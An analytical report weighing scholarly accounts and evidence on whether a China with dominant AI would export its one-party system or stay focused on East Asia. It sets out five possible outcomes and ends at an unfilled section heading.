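# Whether a China with dominant AI would export its political system or stay regionally focused

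## The question and the possible outcomes

China is a one-party state whose artificial intelligence industry is second only to that of the United States. Politicians, AI companies and scholars disagree about what China would do if it had a wide lead in AI. Some expect it to remake other countries' politics along Chinese lines. Others expect it to protect its rulers' hold on power, settle its territorial disputes and dominate East Asia, but take little interest in how countries such as Peru or Norway govern themselves.

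The disagreement matters for current policy. A common view in Washington is that the United States cannot risk slowing its AI development, because China would not slow down too. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes the fear behind that view, which is that an authoritarian government could end up building the most powerful technology in history. That fear depends partly on a guess about what such a government would then do beyond its borders.

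The Chinese Communist Party (the Party) has ruled China since 1949. It commands the army, chooses the heads of government, controls the courts and the press, and allows no rival that could replace it. The political system that China might export is this arrangement, together with the censorship and surveillance that protect it. Beijing treats regime security, meaning the safety of Party rule, as the core of national security. On that view, an exiled dissident in Toronto with a large following is a security matter. This priority doesn't settle whether China would export its system, because rulers preoccupied with their own survival could conclude that other countries' politics are a distraction, or that every working democracy is a threat because of the example it sets.

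### A lead that China does not have

An AI hegemon is a state whose lead in AI gives it more power than any rival or likely coalition of rivals. That power might come from better weapons, faster science, a larger economy, or control of software that other countries cannot do without. A decisive AI lead is one so large that other states could not successfully resist the state that holds it. A hegemon without a decisive lead can fail to get its way with a small country that has nuclear weapons, or one that is willing to suffer rather than give in.

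China holds neither position. In late November 2026, its best models trail the best American ones by roughly four to eight months on most broad measures, and 80,000 Hours puts American computing power for AI at about 16 times China's. The case is hypothetical because China would have to catch up and then pull far ahead.

The range comes from measurements of slightly different things. A May 2026 entry in *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies release most of their strongest models in that form, so the figure is a fair but imperfect proxy for China's position. Epoch AI's direct comparison of China and the US, with data through December 2025, found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months,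 with an average of seven, and that every model at the frontier had been American. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in May 2026.

Some estimates put the countries much closer together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between their top models as closing "almost completely". A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, quoted in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), put the best Chinese models only 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench test in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. These figures conflict with the others less than they seem to, because a lead of a few points on a test can also be a lead of half a year if the leader took that long to gain those points. The gap is also wider on harder tasks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI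 Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, 41 software flaws to exploit. It never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the strongest American models achieved it 20 times on average.

Cyber skills also cause the most alarm. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's Select Committee on the CCP, argued that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in this field. Its evidence is that in September 2026 a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Those dates imply a lag of five months, only slightly less than six. In October, Epoch AI estimated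 that the same company's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber.

The gap may widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, projects that Chinese models will lag by up to nine months as export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) take hold. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that Americans overrate China's prospects because they mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power.

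None of these gaps would be a decisive lead if China were ahead. The United States is months ahead now, and China still refuses American demands on many subjects.

### Five outcomes instead of two

This report considers five possible outcomes because much of what China might do fits neither "export its system" nor "stay regional." If a Chinese consulate pressures a foreign university to cancel a talk, one observer will call it exporting authoritarianism, another will call it defending the Party, and each will count it as support for their view. Using five outcomes leaves less room for such conflicting interpretations.

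| Outcome | What China does | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Regional focus | Seeks primacy in East Asia and settlement of its territorial claims, and leaves other countries' politics alone | The Philippines gives up its claims in the South China Sea under Chinese pressure, and its next election goes ahead without Chinese interference. |
| Protecting the regime abroad | Polices speech and conduct that touch the Party anywhere, without changing how other countries are governed | A Canadian university drops a lecture on Xinjiang after a call from the Chinese consulate, while Canada's courts and elections work as before. |
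| Support on request | Supplies tools, money and training to rulers who ask for help in staying in power | A president who faces mass protests appeals to Beijing, and a loan, a camera network and police instructors arrive within weeks. |
| Active promotion | Works on its own initiative to make other states adopt features of its political system | Chinese diplomats offer a government cheap access to the best AI models if it puts the country's newspapers under ruling-party control. |
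| Imposition | Installs or enforces its political system in other states by coercion | Beijing threatens to disable a country's power grid until parliament bans the opposition. |

Several of these outcomes can hold at once. China could police its critics everywhere and help any ruler who asks, without wanting to convert anyone to its political system. It could also support rulers on request across much of Africa while imposing its system on a single hostile neighbour. The probabilities of the five outcomes therefore need not add up to 100 per cent, and a forecast of imposition is of little use unless it specifies where and in how many countries. One puppet government on China's border would be a grave event, but it would be weak evidence that China exports its system to the world.

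Primacy in East Asia is compatible with all five outcomes. But regional focus also requires China to leave other countries' politics alone, so it is incompatible with active promotion or imposition in the same country.

The lines between neighbouring outcomes are blurry, and it helps to ask what happens when a government declines. A ruler who can turn down Chinese help and hear no more about it is in the territory of support on request. If the offers keep coming, with new inducements attached, that is active promotion. If refusal brings a punishment that the country cannot bear, it is imposition. (A request can also be less spontaneous than it looks, since Beijing can court a ruler until he makes one.)

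A Chinese takeover of Taiwan could fit either outcome. Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory and would say it was settling that claim, while Taiwan's elected government would say China was imposing its political system. It is more useful to classify a takeover as regional focus, because both an expansive China and a limited one would want Taiwan, so what happens to the island would do little to distinguish them. This classification doesn't change the effect on the Taiwanese, who would lose their political system.

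### Intention and effect

China can make autocracy easier elsewhere without aiming to. If a Chinese company sells city cameras with face recognition to anyone who pays, a mayor in a democracy might buy them to catch car thieves, while a dictator might buy them to find protesters and tighten his grip on power. China could also try to spread its system and fail. For example, Beijing might run courses in one-party government for foreign officials who change nothing when they get home.

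Chinese open-weight models show how hard it is to separate seeking influence abroad from exporting a political system. The House Homeland Security Committee sees the models as a deliberate bid to make other countries dependent. It cites an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote of pairing cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is decent evidence that China wants influence and customers, but not yet that it wants to change how those customers are governed. The low prices also have a commercial explanation, since the Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in The Business Times describes a brutal price war in a home market with more than 1,100 large language models. The House investigation also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting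 foreign access to its most advanced models. A government that wanted to spread its politics through those models would have a reason to keep them available abroad, although one that wanted leverage over foreign users might restrict them.

Beijing's intentions matter little to a citizen of a dictatorship that uses Chinese surveillance cameras, but they matter more to a forecaster. The present effects of Chinese exports depend on current prices, buyers and competitors, all of which a decisive AI lead would disrupt. An aim to spread China's political system could survive that change, and Beijing would have more power to pursue it. One rough test of intention is whether Beijing gives anything up for the political result. Turning away a profitable democratic customer, or subsidising only those rulers who copy Chinese institutions, would point to intention in a way that ordinary sales do not.

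### What makes evidence diagnostic

Evidence is diagnostic when one hypothesis makes it clearly more likely than the rival hypothesis does. An observation that fits one hypothesis perfectly is not diagnostic if it fits the other nearly as well.

Take peaceful official statements, with figures that are purely illustrative. Suppose that a China with limited aims would issue such statements with a probability of 95 per cent. A China with expansive aims would issue them with a probability of 80 per cent, since a state that plans to expand gains little by announcing it. Someone starts undecided, at 50 per cent for each hypothesis, and then reads the statements and finds them peaceful. The probability of limited aims becomes:

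(0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

The statements therefore raise the figure by about four percentage points. Collecting more of them helps less than it seems to, because one government issues them all and keeps them consistent, so a reader could guess most of them from the first. Treating ten peaceful statements as independent observations would wrongly raise the figure to about 85 per cent.

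The same invented figures give a very different result if the peaceful statements don't appear. Their absence is four times as likely under expansive aims (20 per cent) as under limited ones (5 per cent), so it would move the undecided reader to 80 per cent for expansive aims. For the same reason, an awkward admission can be stronger evidence than many reassurances.

The arithmetic also helps to show where two people who draw different lessons from the same speech disagree. They may both accept a 95 per cent chance that a China with limited aims would give the speech, but dispute the 80 per cent chance that an expansionist China would. If the second figure is 50 per cent, because an expansionist China would be likelier to boast, a reader who started undecided should now see a 66 per cent chance of limited aims. If it is 95 per cent, the reader should remain undecided.

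China's restraint today also fits both hypotheses, because a China that lacks the power to impose its system on others will not do so even if it wants to. Its conduct where it already has ample leverage is better evidence of its aims.

The report therefore starts with scholars' rival accounts of what Beijing seeks, which supply the hypotheses. It then covers official texts and whether China's aims grew with its power. The next sections cover China's conduct abroad, beginning with the countries where Beijing has the most leverage, followed by surveillance exports, training and media, pressure on critics and governments, and AI products and diplomacy. After this evidence, the report covers what a decisive AI lead would change, since that determines how much of the evidence carries over. It ends by weighing the five outcomes.

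## Comparing the main accounts of what Beijing seeks

Scholars of China's aims mostly agree that the Party sees liberal ideas, and the American power behind them, as a danger to its rule. They disagree about what this fear leads Beijing to do abroad. Some think it wants foreign governments to accept Party rule in China and otherwise takes little interest in their politics. Others think it has to weaken democracy elsewhere to feel safe at home. Still others think it wants deference from much of the developing world and cares less about how those countries are governed.

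Scholars on opposite sides say that China wants to make the world safe for autocracy, a twist on Woodrow Wilson's line about democracy, but they mean different things by it. Jessica Chen Weiss (2019), in *A World Safe for Autocracy?*, means a world in which autocracies can live alongside democracies. Beckley and Brands (2022), in *China's Threat to Global Democracy*, mean one in which China also corrupts and destabilises the democracies.

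### Regime security

Weiss, an American political scientist, argues that the Party needs other countries to accept it rather than copy it. It wants them to treat one-party rule as legitimate, keep trading and stay out of China's affairs, all of which a democracy can do. The Chinese system would also be hard to copy, because a small country would start with almost none of what sustains it in China. China's growth drew on a huge home market and abundant labour. Its rulers depend on a Party that reaches into every part of society, and by 2011 they were spending more on internal security than on the armed forces.

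Her best evidence is China's record at the United Nations. A government that wanted to spread autocracy should defend autocrats reliably, and Beijing hasn't. It voted several times for sanctions on Iran and North Korea. It sold weapons to Sudan during the killings in Darfur, then pressed Khartoum to accept peacekeepers as the 2008 Beijing Olympics approached. In 2011 it voted to refer Libya's dictator, Muammar Qaddafi, to the International Criminal Court, and it didn't veto the resolution authorising military intervention against him. His overthrow made Beijing more careful. During the Syrian civil war it vetoed only resolutions it thought threatened regime change by force.

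This record is evidence against any general loyalty to dictators. It is weaker evidence of what China would do with more power, because Weiss attributes much of the restraint to the consequences of acting otherwise. She says Beijing gave way on Sudan under international pressure and wanted to avoid the political damage of taking unpopular positions. Her later example of Ukraine has the same weakness. In APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, a report of a Stanford seminar, she says that Beijing limits its support for Russia because it fears secondary sanctions (penalties on those who deal with a sanctioned country) more than it values solidarity with another autocracy. Beijing therefore ranks prosperity above solidarity, but a China that no coalition could sanction would not have to choose between them.

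Weiss concedes that China makes life easier for autocrats through its economic example, loans and sales of surveillance equipment, and that its efforts to silence critics damage free speech in democracies. But she says in The China Project's podcast interview *Making the world safe for autocracy* that China has not been the main force behind democracy's decline. On China's aims, she said at the Stanford seminar that its strategy "doesn't hinge on defeating democracy around the world".

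There she also said the Party has three priorities (sovereignty, security and development) that can conflict. For example, Beijing has compromised on some border disputes to improve security at home but refuses to compromise on Taiwan. These conflicts make a campaign against foreign democracies less likely, because it would put trade at risk. The APARC report also describes how provinces and industries with their own interests shape Chinese policy, though most of them have no veto.

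Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, reach a similar conclusion and criticise an American habit of inferring China's aims from its capabilities. They argue that Beijing's aims abroad mostly extend its priorities at home, and that it believes it is reacting to an American plan to break up China and end Party rule. When the United States imposed tariffs of 125 per cent in April 2025, Chinese leaders retaliated with tariffs and limits on rare earths, partly because giving in quickly would have made them look weak at home. The Chinese public shares its leaders' suspicions, with 87.5 per cent of Chinese respondents to a 2024 Tsinghua University survey saying that Washington's goal was to contain China's development.

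A government can feel that it is only reacting and still do a great deal of harm. Chan (2026), in *The Defensive Aggressor*, argues that China's goals of regime stability, prosperity and territorial integrity have stayed the same since 1949, while its growing means make their pursuit look like expansion. After American pressure helped to push a Hong Kong company out of ports at the Panama Canal, Beijing summoned executives of Maersk and MSC, the shipping giants that had temporarily taken them over. China saw itself as securing its trade routes, and others saw coercion. (Rush Doshi reads the same decades as a long plan to displace American order, and Chan has made the textual case for limited aims with David Kang and Jackie Wong. Later sections cover both.)

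The journal China Leadership Monitor describes Xi Jinping's foreign policy as alternating between proactive and reactive phases. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader in the 1980s, had advised the country to hide its capabilities and bide its time. Xi used an opportunity in his first term to move away from that advice.

Scobell and He accept that China's aims could grow, but they think this would almost certainly take a "seismic" event such as the absorption of Taiwan, which they consider extremely unlikely in the near future. Beijing might then redouble its efforts to dominate the South and East China Seas, and later seek a sphere of influence across the western Pacific. A decisive AI lead would probably count as a seismic event too. But even the largest ambition they describe is for dominance at sea and influence over a wider region, which wouldn't require countries such as Indonesia to adopt China's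 political system.

If the regime-security account is right, Beijing should treat a compliant democracy just as well as a compliant dictatorship. It should reward silence about Xinjiang or support over Taiwan, but make no effort to change how a friendly country governs itself. If Beijing has spent substantial money or sacrificed substantial goodwill to make a friendly democracy less democratic, that is strong evidence against the account.

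### An ideological contest

Beckley and Brands quote Weiss's denial that Beijing is making a grand effort to undermine democracy, but argue that her premise supports the opposite conclusion. In their view, a government that lacks its people's free consent can never feel secure. Liberal norms make it less secure because they expose it to punishment for killing protesters, as happened after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, and give its opponents something to demand. Revolutions also spread. Communist governments fell across Central and Eastern Europe in 1989, and a Tunisian fruit seller who set himself on fire in late 2010 started uprisings across much of the Arab world. China used to respond by tightening control at home. Beckley and Brands argue that it is now strong enough to act abroad as well, and that Xi treats rolling back democracy overseas as part of protecting the Party. They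 call this "democracy prevention", a term borrowed from the scholar Jason Brownlee.

Beckley and Brands first cite a change in how the Party thinks about security. China wrote its first formal national security strategy in 2014, under Xi, and they say every other policy now serves to keep the Party in power. Officials also moved from maintaining stability to preventing threats, and they describe dangerous ideas as infections. In Xinjiang the state has locked up more than a million Uyghurs without trial, on the theory that it can treat people before symptoms appear. Beckley and Brands think Beijing applies the same logic abroad. In 2021 Belarus forced down an airliner to seize a dissident, and by their account a Chinese official who headed the UN's aviation body helped shield the Belarusian government from censure.

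Other scholars reach similar conclusions. The Miller Center's *The Irony of China* describes an international order, largely of American design, in which the Party had to democratise or never rise very far. The Party escaped that choice and is now trying to re-engineer the order. Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, has long made a related argument about the Party's hostility to liberal ideas. Dan Tobin, of the US government's National Intelligence University, relies on Xi's own programme for a "new era" in CSIS's *How Xi Jinping's "New Era" Should Have Ended U.S. Debate*. More recently, The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping's "New Era"* discusses the continuity and breadth of the Party's ambitions under Xi. This version of the argument depends on how well official ideology predicts conduct, which is the subject of the next section.

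### From insecurity to democracy prevention

The weak point in this argument is the inference that the Party must weaken democracy abroad because it fears liberal ideas. Whether that follows depends on what exactly the Party fears. It might fear American power, Chinese-speaking critics in exile, or the example of Taiwan. It might also fear democracy itself, even in Botswana or Uruguay, and only that fear would give Beijing a reason to work against democracy everywhere.

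Beckley and Brands's examples mostly concern America and Taiwan rather than small, distant democracies such as Uruguay. Protesters in Tiananmen Square built a replica of the Statue of Liberty, and protesters in Hong Kong waved American flags thirty years later. Taiwan's democracy disproves the Party's claim that Chinese culture and democracy are incompatible.

Contagion gives Beijing more reason to worry about some countries than about others. The revolutions of 1989 spread among communist governments that had depended on Moscow, and those of 2011 spread among countries that share a language. Beijing therefore has good reason to worry about Taiwan, and perhaps about an uprising in Vietnam, where another communist party rules, but little reason to worry about elections in Africa. Two decades after 1989, the Party was still in power even though democracies outnumbered autocracies by 100 to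 78, by Beckley and Brands's own figures.

They reply that fast growth made the pressure bearable, and that growth has now slowed. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that an autocracy can never feel secure, so their essay supports both forecasts. If prosperity calmed the Party before, the wealth and better surveillance that came with a decisive AI lead might calm it again. If nothing can calm it, a China with dominant AI would be as frightened as it is today and much better able to act on its fear.

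Suppose Beijing works against democracy in a country only when the gain to the Party's security outweighs the loss of money, trade and goodwill. Weiss's argument implies that the gain is close to zero in most countries, while Beckley and Brands's argument implies that it is positive almost everywhere. China's restraint towards most democracies doesn't show which argument is right, because interference today could lose China more than it gains even if the gain is real. In 2021, the EU froze a pending investment agreement after Beijing sanctioned EU officials in reply to Western sanctions over Xinjiang.

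With a decisive AI lead, Beijing would fear such retaliation much less. It would still have no reason to bother with Uruguay if the gain is close to zero, but if the gain is positive, much of today's restraint would disappear.

Beckley and Brands establish that a defensive motive, such as the Party's fear, does not guarantee restraint abroad. But weakening a democracy is different from exporting China's system to it. A disinformation campaign might leave a country bitterly divided but still holding elections, with institutions no more like China's than before.

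Weiss also argues that the Party welcomes dysfunction in democracies because it looks better by comparison, but can benefit from this dysfunction without having planned it. She also warns that treating China as an ideological enemy could turn it into one.

Beckley and Brands' prediction is at least easy to check. They expect Beijing to spread its surveillance technology more widely, including to governments that don't want it. A country that wants access to the Chinese market would have to let Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, build its 5G network, and one that wants a loan would have to accept Chinese surveillance equipment in its capital. Such a bargain would be active promotion if Beijing's aim was political and the other government could refuse without serious harm. It would be close to imposition if Beijing were withholding AI that a modern economy could not do without.

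Some of the disagreement is over what counts as exporting a "model". In *Exporting Authoritarianism*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, the China scholar Elizabeth Economy says that Beijing exports elements of its system, though not the Communist Party itself. Her examples include courses for foreign officials on controlling the media and managing civil society. Weiss, on the same programme, sees admirers copying China and companies selling for profit. The two could agree on every fact about a course, including whether the foreign government requested it or Beijing pushed it, and still disagree about whether it was an export.

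Economy also counts the case of the NBA, the American basketball league. China punished the league by cancelling broadcasts of its games after a Houston Rockets manager tweeted in support of protesters in Hong Kong. Of the five outcomes, this belongs under protecting the regime abroad, because Beijing wanted only silence about Hong Kong.

### Partial hegemony

In *China's Vision for a New World Order* (2020), Nadège Rolland drew on official statements, Chinese scholars' writings and private discussions with Chinese experts to conclude that China's elites envision a "partial, loose, and malleable hegemony". It would be partial because China would have a sphere of influence rather than rule the world, and loose because Beijing would not directly control foreign governments. It would be malleable because membership would not depend on geography, culture or ideology, so a distant democracy could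 belong if it respected the primacy of Beijing's interests.

The sphere would be much bigger than a region, covering large parts of the developing world. Rolland sees it as a modern form of the arrangement that prevailed in East Asia for centuries, in which smaller kingdoms acknowledged the Chinese emperor's superiority and kept their autonomy.

The design is this loose partly because the Party has no creed to spread. In testimony to a US congressional commission, *A World Order Modeled by China*, Rolland (2020) says that Beijing objects to the present order because China has less influence than its power deserves and because liberal norms threaten the Party's legitimacy. The Party no longer has a theory of world revolution to offer instead. It mostly promotes opposition to Western dominance, to universal values and to the idea that democracy is the superior system. That is a poor basis for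 converting anyone, though it may appeal to rulers who are tired of lectures about human rights.

The sources are the weakest part of Rolland's study. She acknowledges that outsiders have no access to the leadership's thinking and that many scholars in Xi's China prudently repeat the official line. To show that the ideas of some less prominent scholars matter, she cites their state research grants. Her method is also open to Scobell and He's objection that grand strategy is found more in scholars' publications than in political leaders' plans. Rolland can answer that the Party assigned these scholars the job of imagining a new order. Their work is therefore decent evidence of what the Party wants to hear, but weaker evidence of what it would do.

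The vision itself also contains a tension. In an October 2020 brief with the same title, Rolland writes that China would not necessarily want other countries to replicate its political system, but would prefer them to suppress liberal values and would encourage them to mirror its policies on matters such as law, education and the media. If Ghana's elected government deferred to Beijing on everything Beijing cares about, Ghanaian newspapers could still report on Xinjiang, and the opposition could still campaign against a Chinese port deal. Beijing might tolerate this, or it might press the government to rein in the newspapers. In the second case, a demand for deference would have become active promotion, even if no one in Beijing had set out to spread one-party rule. China seems more likely to export parts of its system this way than through a plan to spread it worldwide.

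The brief also comes closer than the other accounts to describing an AI hegemon. Rolland suggests that partial hegemony could be a step towards full hegemony if China has the means and no countervailing power emerges. Military force would probably also become an option as China's power went uncontested within its sphere. A decisive AI lead would, by definition, remove the countervailing power. This suggests a wider sphere and rougher methods. It doesn't show that China would use those methods to install one-party governments, since China might accept any obedient government.

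Fravel (2025), in *China*, finds a similar mixture of restraint and entitlement. He describes Beijing's vision for the near and medium term as one in which sovereign states don't intervene in each other's affairs, but also one in which a state's influence should match its capabilities and great powers have special prerogatives. A government that believed this and held a decisive AI lead could feel entitled to much greater influence over other states.

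Rolland's view is closer to Weiss's than the word "hegemony" suggests. Rolland, Weiss, Scobell and He all describe Beijing's vision as parochial. But the sphere Rolland describes takes in Africa, Latin America and Oceania, which makes it hard to call regional. Weiss is sceptical that any single plan connects these places. On the CFR podcast she called the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending and construction, more of a "bumper sticker slogan", whereas Rolland treats it as the backbone of the new order.

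Rolland disputes the ideological account, warning that familiar examples of expansion and empire will mislead anyone trying to understand China's plans. Beckley and Brands open their essay with such examples: Athens and Sparta, revolutionary France and the Cold War. They could answer that excluding liberal ideas from a sphere of influence amounts to democracy prevention, and they would have a point about the press.

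### Where the accounts part

All three accounts predict that China will seek control of Taiwan, police its critics abroad and help friendly rulers who ask, so none of that conduct would help show which account is right.

A democracy that gives Beijing everything it wants would be a much better test of these accounts. If Weiss is right, Beijing would leave it alone. If Beckley and Brands are right, Beijing would still have a reason to weaken it, because a successful democracy sets a bad example whatever its foreign policy. Rolland's account suggests that Beijing would tolerate the elections but put pressure on the press.

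Vietnam helps test whether ideology dominates Chinese policy, because it is a one-party communist state with rival claims in the South China Sea. Beckley and Brands themselves list it among the countries that fear Chinese coercion. If ideology dominated, Beijing should go easier on Vietnam than on the Philippines, a democracy with similar claims. If Beijing cared more about security or deference, its treatment of each country should depend on how that country handles the dispute. Southeast Asia, which Thomas Pepinsky and Weiss have studied, has both democracies and dictatorships.

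The table applies each account to a China with a decisive AI lead. None of the accounts covers that case, so the entries are inferences from their reasoning.

| Outcome | Regime security | Ideological contest | Partial hegemony | Do the accounts part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional focus | Likely, though the region could grow to include the western Pacific | Unlikely, because democracies elsewhere still threaten the Party | Unlikely, because the sphere covers much of the developing world | Yes |
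| Protecting the regime abroad | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | No |
| Support on request | Likely, for useful rulers of any kind | Very likely, with a preference for autocrats | Likely, for rulers who defer | Only on who gets the help |
| Active promotion | Unlikely | Likely, even in friendly democracies | Likely for controls on media and speech, unlikely for one-party rule | Yes, most clearly in friendly democracies |
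| Imposition | Very unlikely | Possible, starting with surveillance systems that governments cannot afford to refuse | Possible against defiant states, to secure obedience more than a particular system | Yes, on both likelihood and purpose |

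## Reading official Chinese statements as evidence of intent

The Party publishes a great deal about what it wants, and scholars disagree about how much of it to believe. These texts deserve attention because the Party chooses its words unusually carefully. Leaders speak in set phrases that officials and newspapers repeat, and a new phrase in an important document usually means that someone senior wanted it there.

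One method is to compare the same kind of document over time. Every five years the Party holds a congress, where its leader delivers a long report on policy. Before the October 2017 congress, Carnegie Endowment (2017) reviewed earlier ones and noted that in 2012 the leadership had complained for the first time of "neo-interventionism", meaning mostly Western military intervention in other countries. It attributed the addition to events in Libya and Syria. A phrase that leaders add after a shock is better evidence of what worries them than one they have repeated for decades, and this addition fits Weiss's view that the fall of Qaddafi made Beijing more careful.

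Another way is to compare official and semi-official texts. *Chinese Politics Since Hu Jintao* (2023) uses the differences between them to reconstruct a struggle between the Party's left and right behind a show of unity. The method resembles Kremlinology, the Cold War practice of inferring Soviet politics from Soviet newspapers. It also makes it harder to say what "China" wants, because official texts may reflect an argument between factions rather than an agreed plan.

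### Counting the Party's words

*What Does China Want?*, a 2025 article in International Security by the political scientists Kang, Wong and Chan, is the best-known recent study, and it relies heavily on counting. It uses software to analyse about 12,000 articles from the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, and more than 300 speeches by Xi. It also draws on Qiushi, the magazine in which the Party explains its policies.

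The paper concentrates on three phrases from official Chinese statements. People who fear China's ambitions often quote two of them, "struggle" and "the East is rising and the West is declining", as signs of aggressive plans. The third, "no intention to replace the United States", is a reassurance that gets much less attention.

According to a review on the Sinica podcast's website, the study found that "struggle," which sounds belligerent in English, overwhelmingly refers to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty. *What China Doesn't Want* (2025), Kang, Wong and Chan's shorter version of the argument for Foreign Affairs, reports that the phrase about East and West had appeared in only 32 People's Daily articles, and that Xi often follows it by saying that China doesn't intend to change or replace the United States. Xi gave 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 that referred to the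 United States, and their dominant theme was cooperation. The three also closely read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, in Chinese and in English, and found no mention of a desire to be a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone.

"What Does China Want?" concludes that China's aims are unambiguous, enduring and limited. It calls them unambiguous because Chinese leaders keep naming the same concerns, which are borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations. It calls them enduring because almost every major issue dates back at least to the nineteenth century, under the Qing dynasty, and Xi created none of China's core interests. It calls them limited because China's claims have not grown even though its power has.

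*What Does China Want?* argues that China "is not exporting ideology", its most important claim for a forecast about political systems. It contrasts the Party's creed, "socialism with Chinese characteristics", which is not a general model for the world, with the American claim to represent global values. Kang and colleagues also cite a 2023 internal speech in which Xi presented China's domestic success as a model for faster growth in developing countries but emphasised that China could not export it. Leaders have less reason to reassure foreigners in an internal speech, so this is better evidence than remarks at a summit. But Xi was addressing officials who would act on what he said, so the speech may not reflect his private views.

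The finding on "struggle" is useful mainly because it shows that the word is poor evidence of coming war. But the finding isn't evidence of restraint, since a government can worry about corruption at home and still have plans for its neighbours.

Chinese leaders don't say they want hegemony, but this is weaker evidence that they don't want it than it seems. In Chinese political language, hegemony is an accusation, usually against the United States, so a leader who wanted dominance would call it something else. A reader commenting on Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter essay that defends the study, noted that imperial Japan described its empire as a "co-prosperity sphere" against Western imperialism. He suspected that China's official language would look very similar whether or not it wanted hegemony.

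He may be right about hegemony, but a plan to spread an ideology is harder to keep out of official texts. Soviet leaders said openly that communism would triumph across the world, because foreign communists had to hear the message to act on it. If the Party wanted foreign parties to copy its system, it would probably tell them so. Its silence is therefore moderately good evidence against a campaign to export its system, but much weaker evidence against a quieter effort to make other governments censor more.

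Kang and colleagues also make some of the texts sound more inward-looking than they are. They write that Xi, in his 2021 speech for the Party's centenary, mentioned foreign policy only to repeat China's opposition to aggressive actions overseas. But Xi also promised to advance the Belt and Road Initiative and to build "a human community with a shared future", and claimed that China had created "a new model for human advancement". None of this is a call for hegemony, but the last claim suggests that the model is not meant only for China.

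Their treatment of the United Nations has a similar gap. They cite Xi's Global Governance Initiative of September 2025, which calls for preserving the UN-based system, as a sign that China does not want to overturn it. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* (2025) describes a Chinese effort to make international institutions less liberal by writing Party principles into their documents and placing Chinese officials in leading positions. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Beijing can keep the UN while changing its principles.

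### Four letters and a reply

The study drew criticism, and International Security printed four letters about it and a reply from Kang, Wong and Chan in its Summer 2026 issue (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2026).

Jamie Gruffydd-Jones welcomes the study's challenge to the consensus that China seeks hegemony, but argues in his *Correspondence* (2026) that its data cover "what China says it wants" and not what it wants. The study concedes that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but answers that they are at least what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that a government can want its people to believe things it does not believe itself.

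That objection is correct, though the texts still have some value. The 12,000 articles establish the Party's line very well, but without an estimate of what an expansionist China would say, they do little to show which kind of government would adopt that line.

Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that counting how often terms appear can miss crucial evidence, and that a search for "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to criticize it. Chinese leaders often complain about "certain countries" or "external forces", and their audience knows whom they mean. When Xi said in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were containing China, foreign newspapers treated it as news partly because he had named the United States.

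This weakens the finding on the 176 speeches in particular. Xi is more likely to name the United States when he is hosting an American president or writing to an American business group, and he will talk about cooperation on those occasions. He is more likely to leave the name out when he warns Party officials about containment. The sample therefore leans towards friendly occasions, and the study would find the dominant theme to be friendly even if Xi's overall view were hostile. The bias matters less for judging whether China would export its political system. Veiled attacks on Washington would show that Xi regards America as an enemy, which nearly everyone already believes, but would reveal little about what political system he wants for countries such as Kenya.

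Others who study Party language have had similar trouble with counts. China Media Project, which analyses Chinese political discourse, complained that spreadsheets of keywords from one of Xi's congress reports had sometimes added to the confusion. Lingua Sinica found that Xi's appearances in People's Daily headlines fell by 21 per cent in 2025, but warned against reading this as a loss of power because he still appeared far more often than his colleagues, whose appearances had hardly changed.

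A rare phrase can also matter more than a common one. Chinese officials sometimes describe the country as "advancing towards the center of the world stage". The Center for Strategic Translation, which translates and explains Party language, traces the phrase to a 2011 People's Daily editorial and says that China intends to get there by 2049. Most of the leadership's other aspirations for 2049 concern domestic affairs, so this is one of the few statements of what a fully restored China would mean for other countries. A study that searched for this phrase instead of "struggle" would have found fewer examples, but more of them would have been about the rest of the world. However, the phrase is vague and expresses a wish for status, which China could have without changing how other countries are governed.

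Ghiselli and Hall also say that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, its "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen" along with its capabilities. They point to clashes with its neighbours, which they think the study seriously overlooks. A government that has wanted the same reef for seventy years becomes much more dangerous when it can take it, so this objection holds even if the Party hasn't lied about anything. That makes it more important for a forecast about AI than the objection about euphemisms.

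The remaining letters are by Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou, of the Swedish Defence University, and Rush Doshi, whose book on China's long-term strategy is one of the study's main targets. Kang, Wong and Chan have continued to defend their case outside the journal, writing in East Asia Forum's *China’s ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks* (2026) that Chinese leaders have been "clear and consistent" in describing modest goals.

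### Whether teaching restraint at home enforces it

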